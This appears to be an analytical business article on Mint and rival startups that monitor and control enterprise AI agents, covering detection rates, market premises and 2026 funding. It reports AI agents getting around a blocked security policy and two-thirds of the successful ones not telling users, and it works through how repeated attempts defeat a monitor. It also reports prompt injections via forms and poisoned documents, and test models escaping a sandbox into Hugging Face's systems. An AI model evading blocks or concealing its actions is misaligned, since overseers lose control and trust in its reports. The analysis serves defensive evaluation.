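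Most of the noise came from developers' coding agents, which open network tunnels, read stored credentials and download packages as part of normal work. Older detection tools flag this activity as the early stages of a break-in. A product designed for agents should be able to recognise much of it as routine, which is the best argument for Mint's approach. A comparison on the same set of alerts would show how much noise the product removes.

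### Mint's study of blocked agents

Mint has also studied what agents do after a basic security policy blocks them. According to Faisal, about one in three tried to find another way. One in five of those attempts succeeded, and two-thirds of the agents that succeeded never told the user. These figures imply that roughly 7% of all blocked agents found another way, and roughly 4% did so without telling the user.

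This calculation assumes that each agent tried only once. The one-in-five success rate is per attempt, and an agent can make several. If each agent that tried made three attempts, with an independent one-in-five chance each time, about half of them would get through at least once. About 16% of all blocked agents would then have succeeded.

Faisal doesn't report how many agents Mint studied, which models they used, what the policy prohibited or whether the agents were doing real work for customers. The mix of agents could matter a lot. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one of the four agents, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, accounted for most of the events in which an agent ran up against a boundary. A similar imbalance in Mint's sample would make "one in three" a poor guide to any particular agent.

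It is also unclear what Mint counted as another way. Claude Code and Codex both encourage a blocked agent to look for a safer alternative. If Mint counted these alternatives, its one-in-three figure includes agents doing what their makers intended. The two-thirds that didn't tell the user would be more worrying, though an agent that used a permitted alternative may have had little to report.

A check that performs well on single actions is also less reliable against repeated attempts. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three different ways to do the same harm, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%. At Mint's 1% miss rate, the chance is about 3%. Both figures assume independent attempts. A check that catches a danger once will often catch it again, but an agent that changes its approach after each refusal may eventually find one that the check misses.

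The agents that don't tell anyone also make detection harder to measure. A company that counts missed threats from users' reports will count too few. If a check caught 99 serious actions and missed three, and users learned of only one of the three, the company would calculate a detection rate of 99% when the true rate was about 97%.

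## The case for paying a separate company to do this

A company that wants to supervise its agents can use the controls that come with them, add a product from a large supplier it already pays, or hire a specialist such as Mint. Mint's investors are betting that many companies will hire a specialist. Their case depends on four premises:

1. Companies will run many agents with real access to their systems.
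2. Those agents will cause losses worth paying to prevent.
3. The makers of the models and the large software platforms will not supply adequate protection themselves.
4. A young specialist can keep its place once they try.

An investor who gave each of the four premises an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all are true at about 41%. But the premises probably aren't independent. If agents spread quickly and cause expensive losses, demand for protection will rise, but Microsoft and other large suppliers will also have more reason to compete by selling it.

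### Many agents with real access

*Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC expects companies to have more than a billion agents by 2029, around 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies there were about 25 million agents in 2025 and that the number will grow about 2.5-fold each year. The total depends heavily on what counts as an agent, since a sub-agent that exists for two minutes and an assistant that runs all year could each count as one.

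What agents can access matters more than how many there are. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that agents had write access to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations, to email at 40% and to code repositories at 25%. At 8%, they could change the identity provider, the system that controls who can log in to what. Netskope, which sells security software, sponsored the survey. But security teams can look up an agent's access, so their answers should be more reliable on this than on vaguer questions. The figures may still be too low, because respondents can't report the access of agents they don't know about.

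Companies could also limit what their agents can do. A retailer that lets agents draft emails but not send them, and read the orders database but not change it, faces less risk and has less reason to buy a monitor. Agents also did very little of the world's digital work until recently. Onyx Security, a rival of Mint, estimates that they carried out under 1% of all actions in 2025, and its chief executive expects them to carry out the majority "in the near future" (Ynetnews' *Onyx Security raises $113 million as demand grows for tools*). Onyx profits if customers believe that forecast. Even so, this is the best supported of the four premises, because many companies have already given agents enough access to do damage.

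### Losses worth paying to prevent

Trellix, which sells security software, surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that 95% of the companies had at least one insider incident in the previous year that was "linked" to an agent or another autonomous system.

An insider incident usually means harm involving someone with legitimate access, and "linked" is a loose word. An agent that leaked customer records would count, and an employee who carelessly gave an agent a confidential file might too. The 587 companies that had insider incidents attributed, on average, 28% of them to AI and autonomous systems, 43% to careless or accidental actions by trusted people, and 29% to deliberate abuse. Pogorelec points out that the 95% doesn't measure how many incidents were serious.

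A large company can also be among the 95% with very few incidents per agent. If it runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.3% chance of a linked incident in a year, it has about a 95% chance of at least one that year.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal processes, polled cybersecurity leaders and found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an "agent-related security incident" in the past year. That term could cover a planted instruction that the agent ignored as well as a stolen database. Only 36% of those polled said they could contain an incident in under 24 hours, according to Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*. ServiceNow also sells products to address such incidents. Willing (2026), in *ServiceNow Moves to Lock Down Enterprise AI Agents With Autonomous Security Portfolio*, reports that in August the company announced six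 groups of security capabilities for companies that use agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found a lower rate in a survey commissioned by Token Security, another seller. Nearly two-thirds of the 418 respondents reported agent-related incidents, according to The Paypers. Of the organisations with incidents, 61% had data exposed and 43% had their operations disrupted, so roughly 40% of all respondents reported a data exposure. These figures are more informative than a count of incidents, but they don't show what the incidents cost.

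Part of the gap between 95%, 88% and about 65% could be real. The Cloud Security Alliance ran its survey in January, and Trellix and ServiceNow published theirs in October, when companies were using more agents. The respondents also came from different countries and sizes of company. But a seller chooses the question and decides whether to publish the answer, and a low figure would do little to help sales. The respondents also have reason to report incidents, because they have to ask their boards for money. In Trellix's survey, 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

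The surveys therefore support only the claim that many large companies have had some trouble involving an agent. Whether prevention is worth the money depends on how much that trouble costs. Suppose a serious incident costs the retailer $500,000, and Mint's software stops 99% of them, in line with its claimed detection rate. At the $100,000 a year in Mint's AWS listing, the subscription would pay for itself if the retailer would otherwise have about one such incident every five years.

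Reviewing false alarms can cost more than the software. At Mint's 10% ceiling, the retailer's reviewers would spend about 10,000 hours a year on harmless actions, or $500,000 at $50 an hour. Buying the software would then break even only if the retailer would otherwise have more than one serious incident a year. At a 1% false alarm rate, about one every three years would be enough.

Few published incidents come close to a loss of $500,000. The Medicare breach, the false police tip and the Replit deletion all seem to have done little lasting damage. A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Kliger, chief executive of the agent security company Zenity, called it an "industry-defining moment" in an interview for *SoftBank, Hitachi,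 LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026). But OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and a monitor on Hugging Face's own agents wouldn't have stopped them. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary retailer needs such a monitor.

Some evidence suggests that security controls reduce losses. In BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), respondents who used at least seven AI-related controls were less likely to report significant harm from AI-related threats than those who used three or fewer. But the groups contained only 18 and 26 people, and the controls ranged from governance processes to password and key management. Companies that have adopted seven controls are probably also better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

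### Protection from the makers and the large platforms

A specialist can cover agents from rival makers with one tool. The retailer might use Claude Code and Codex for programming, Microsoft Copilot for office work and a customer service agent inside Salesforce. With only the built-in controls, it would have four sets of policies and logs. Anthropic has little commercial reason to build controls for OpenAI's agents that are as good as those for its own. Zenity (2026) advertises a single layer of controls for all the main coding agents, ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot, Google's Gemini and agents that customers build on the three largest cloud services.

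Using a specialist also means that a model's maker doesn't have to judge its own product. The maker benefits when customers let agents run with few interruptions, and it can lose sales if a failure is publicised. Outside researchers have found flaws that the platforms had missed. Capsule Security discovered a critical one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and another in Salesforce's Agentforce, both products for building agents. In each case an attacker could plant instructions in a form meant for sales enquiries, Security Boulevard reports. Zenity's researchers showed that an attacker could use a poisoned document uploaded to ChatGPT to steal files from a connected Google Drive.

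These discoveries show that a platform's own testing isn't enough, but not that customers need to buy the discoverer's product, since all of a platform's customers benefit when it fixes a reported flaw. A company that is good at finding flaws may also not be as good at stopping new attacks.

The makers have also been more open about their checks than Mint has. Anthropic had Apollo Research attack Claude Code's classifier and published the classifier's 17% miss rate, while the launch coverage of Mint gives a 99% figure without describing the test. An independent company's monitor can also make the same errors as the maker's if it runs on the maker's model. Mint says it trains its own models, which should reduce that risk.

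In June, Anthropic announced that it had integrated technology from Onyx, a specialist, to help businesses adopt AI more securely, according to Ynetnews. This suggests that at least one AI maker doesn't plan to do everything itself. It is less encouraging for Mint, which has to compete with Onyx and its endorsement from Anthropic.

Large security companies can offer the same independence as startups. Palo Alto Networks sells security software to many big companies and doesn't make one of the leading models. It bought Koi, a startup that supervises agents on employees' computers, and has kept adding to the product. The company's *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) describes a model that recognises new agents before they appear on any list. Customers can write rules for Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity that block an action or make the agent ask first.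 Koi also detects employees who sign in to a coding agent with a personal account on a work computer. These features cover much of what Mint offers under discover, observe and control.

Microsoft can compete through bundling, which means selling several products together for one price. It already supplies many companies with their office software, sign-in system and AI assistant, and it is developing Guardian Agents to contain risky agents. If it adds these controls to existing contracts, the retailer's security team can switch them on without vetting a new supplier or asking for more money. The bundled version may be good enough even if it is worse than Mint's.

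Buyers seem to like this arrangement. In March 2026, BCG and the research network GLG asked 302 CISOs whose AI tools they used for security. 63% used tools from large platforms such as Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and 29% used tools from security startups. Respondents could name several kinds of supplier, and the question covered all AI tools for security, not only those that supervise agents. BCG says the platforms lead because customers want fewer separate tools, and that startups win where the large companies have gaps.

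In 2026, there is a gap in companies' control over their agents. Among 70 respondents who answered a more detailed question, 17% had guardrails for agents' actions in use and another 34% were piloting them. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 91% of organisations learn of an agent's actions only after they happen. But the platforms may close this gap themselves.

Free controls reduce how much a specialist can save a customer. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's built-in check caught 83% of dangerous actions. If the retailer would otherwise lose $500,000 a year to its coding agents, that check saves it $415,000. Even if Mint caught 99% of what remained, it would save only another $84,000, less than its listed price. If the same losses came from an agent that the retailer built itself, with no check, Mint could save $495,000. The two detection rates come from different tests, so the exact sums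 mean little, but they suggest that Mint's best customers are companies with a mix of agents, many of them built in-house.

Record-keeping is also becoming cheap. Asymptote Labs, founded by two engineers, gives away an open-source tool that records what agents do. According to AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026), a Wall Street trading firm found the pair after trying the tool on its own machines. A company with capable engineers could combine a free recorder with the agents' own controls and buy nothing more, though it would have to maintain the combination itself.

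The premise that makers and platforms won't supply adequate protection is, as stated, the weakest of the four. The narrower claim that no single maker will protect all of a company's different agents is more plausible. But even if that is true, Mint would still have to compete with Palo Alto Networks and ServiceNow, and with other startups.

### A specialist's chances against larger rivals

The best evidence that a specialist can last is the growth of those that started earlier. Zenity says it has tripled its revenue in each of the past two years and is on course to do so again. It has more than 230 employees, and the research firm Gartner called it the "company to beat" in managing AI agents. Rein Security says its revenue has grown eightfold since January (Orbach, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A*). Growth rates like these are easier to reach from a low base, for example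 when revenue rises from $100,000 to $800,000.

Some of the named customers are also connected to investors. SoftBank Corp., which provided a testimonial for Zenity, belongs to the same group as SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which invested in Zenity. Bay, another Tel Aviv startup, names the chipmaker Micron as a customer, and Micron's venture fund invested in its Series A (Dina, 2026, *Bay raises $50m for AI agent security after nine months in stealth*). A buyer can learn less from such customers than from those with no stake, though they may be satisfied with the product, and using a product is a sensible way to judge an investment.

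A specialist could also choose a market that American platforms find hard to serve. NeuralTrust, from Barcelona, offers European banks and governments a supplier that isn't American (Dina (2026), in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Microsoft would still be an American supplier even if it copied NeuralTrust's features. Mint has not announced a comparable niche. It presents itself as the simplest way to supervise every kind of agent, and the large platforms are likely to claim the same.

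Simplicity also makes a product easier to replace. Bay says customers can install its software in under five minutes, and Mint advertises integration "in minutes". If both are right, a customer could try a rival in an afternoon. But the customer might not want to lose what the old monitor has accumulated, such as months of records, policies that staff have adjusted and a baseline of how each agent normally behaves. A new monitor would have to learn that baseline again and would probably raise more false alarms while it did.

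Specialists also depend on other companies for access. Mint can check a Claude Code action before it runs only if Anthropic provides somewhere to attach the check, or if Mint finds another place to intercept the action. An agent maker that began selling its own monitor for agents from different companies could give that product better information than it gives outsiders. Customers would object, and regulators might too, but a startup could run out of money before their objections had any effect.

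About half of the CISOs in BCG's survey expected AI to raise security spending for only one or two years before growth returned to normal.

A specialist's investors can still profit if a larger company buys it. Wiz, whose founders Faisal lists among Mint's backers, sold security software that worked across the rival clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2025 Google agreed to buy it for $32 billion. Koi's investors also sold, to Palo Alto Networks. For customers, the buyer may improve the product, as Palo Alto Networks says it has done with Koi, but it may also raise the price or favour its own products.

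### Ten financings of 2026

Some headlines about these companies give the size of a single funding round, while others give the total raised so far. *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents* (Metinko, 2026) reports that Raindrop, which detects agents that fail in live use, raised $35 million in September. *Raindrop Series A takes it to $50m for agent monitoring* (Dina, 2026) gives $50 million because it includes $15 million that Raindrop had raised earlier. Onyx's total of $153 million likewise includes $40 million reported in March in SiliconANGLE's *Bold Security and Onyx Security raise $40M each* (2026).

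The figures for Rein come from Wheatley's *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (2026) and from Orbach. Orbach's *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (2026) covers Dante, and Globes' *Israeli AI security co Bay raises $50m* (2026) confirms how much Bay raised in each of its two rounds.

| Company | Announced | Amount | What the amount covers | Approach |
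|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million | Series C | Allows, changes or blocks actions across many makers' agents |
| Onyx | About July | $113 million | Series B (total raised: $153 million) | Manages agents' permissions, tracks their actions and intervenes |
| Straiker | 30 June | $64 million | Series A (total raised: $85 million) | Finds, tests and protects agents |
| Bay | 10 November | $50 million | Series A of $37 million and seed of $13 million | Compares each proposed action with the task and the session so far |
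| Raindrop | 16 September | $35 million | Series A (total raised: $50 million) | Detects agents that fail in live use |
| Mint | 1 December | $35 million | Series A of $27 million and a seed round | Finds agents, watches them and blocks risky actions |
| Rein | 8 October | $25 million | Series A (total raised: $35 million) | Runs beside each agent and learns its normal behaviour |
| NeuralTrust | 18 June | $20 million | Seed | Puts one control layer over all of a company's agents |
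| Dante | 24 November | $10 million | Seed | Connects agents' actions to the employees responsible |
| Capsule | April | $7 million | Seed | Checks an agent's intent before each tool call |

The amounts add up to $484 million. Counting only each company's latest round gives $463 million. Adding the reported running totals gives about $570 million, which can make the market look over $100 million bigger than the year's rounds justify. Mint's $35 million is about 7% of the $484 million. Zenity raised more than three times as much as Mint in one round, after several more years of work.

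The table leaves out several competitors. Neo Security raised $100 million in July to build its own control layer (SiliconANGLE, *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer*, 2026). Eight days later, SiliconANGLE reported that Act Security, which limits agents' access, had raised $60 million (*Act Security raises $60M to take action against agentic access sprawl*, 2026). AIR Security, which screens instructions and tools before an agent uses them, launched with $50 million in September (SiliconANGLE, *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents*, 2026). Geordie AI raised $30 million to provide "air traffic control" for agents (Kahn, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, 2026).

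The market would have to become large to support them all. At Mint's list price, the ten companies in the table would need a total of about 970 customers, each subscribing for five years, for their revenue to equal the $484 million they announced. Large customers may pay far more than the list price, but investors also want a large return.

### What a financing shows

A financing shows that investors expect a company, or someone who buys it, to make money. But an investor who puts equal sums into ten startups breaks even if one returns ten times the investment and the other nine return nothing, so investors could back Mint even if they thought it would probably fail.

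Some investors are backing the field more than any one company. Assaf Rappaport, the chief executive and a co-founder of Wiz, invested in Bay. Faisal says Wiz founders also backed Mint, and if Rappaport is one of them, he has money in two companies that sell much the same thing. Microsoft is developing its own controls, but its venture fund, M12, also invested in Bay.

If each of Mint's roughly 30 employees costs $250,000 a year, $35 million would pay for the current team for more than four years, though it will run out sooner if Mint grows as planned. Even so, Mint is unlikely to close during a customer's one-year contract.

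Before they fund a startup, investors usually question its customers and watch its product work, but they rarely measure how many dangerous actions the product misses. They also compete for popular deals, which leaves less time for checking. Lazarus (2026) reports that when Runlayer, another company that governs agents, raised $30 million, the investor Vinod Khosla wanted "to buy every available dollar of the round." His eagerness shows great confidence in Runlayer's prospects, but it doesn't measure how well the company's software works.

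Startups sometimes announce evidence along with their funding, and that evidence needs to be checked separately. Bay said in its announcement that Fortune 100 companies had used its platform to triple their use of autonomous agents. Dina notes that Bay didn't name the companies or explain how it measured the increase. Agent use has grown quickly almost everywhere, so those companies might have tripled theirs without Bay.

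Renewals would be better evidence, because a customer deciding whether to pay for a second year has seen how many alerts were real, how often the software blocked legitimate work and whether a cheaper control would have been enough. Mint is too young to have many customers at that stage, and most of its rivals in the table are not much older.
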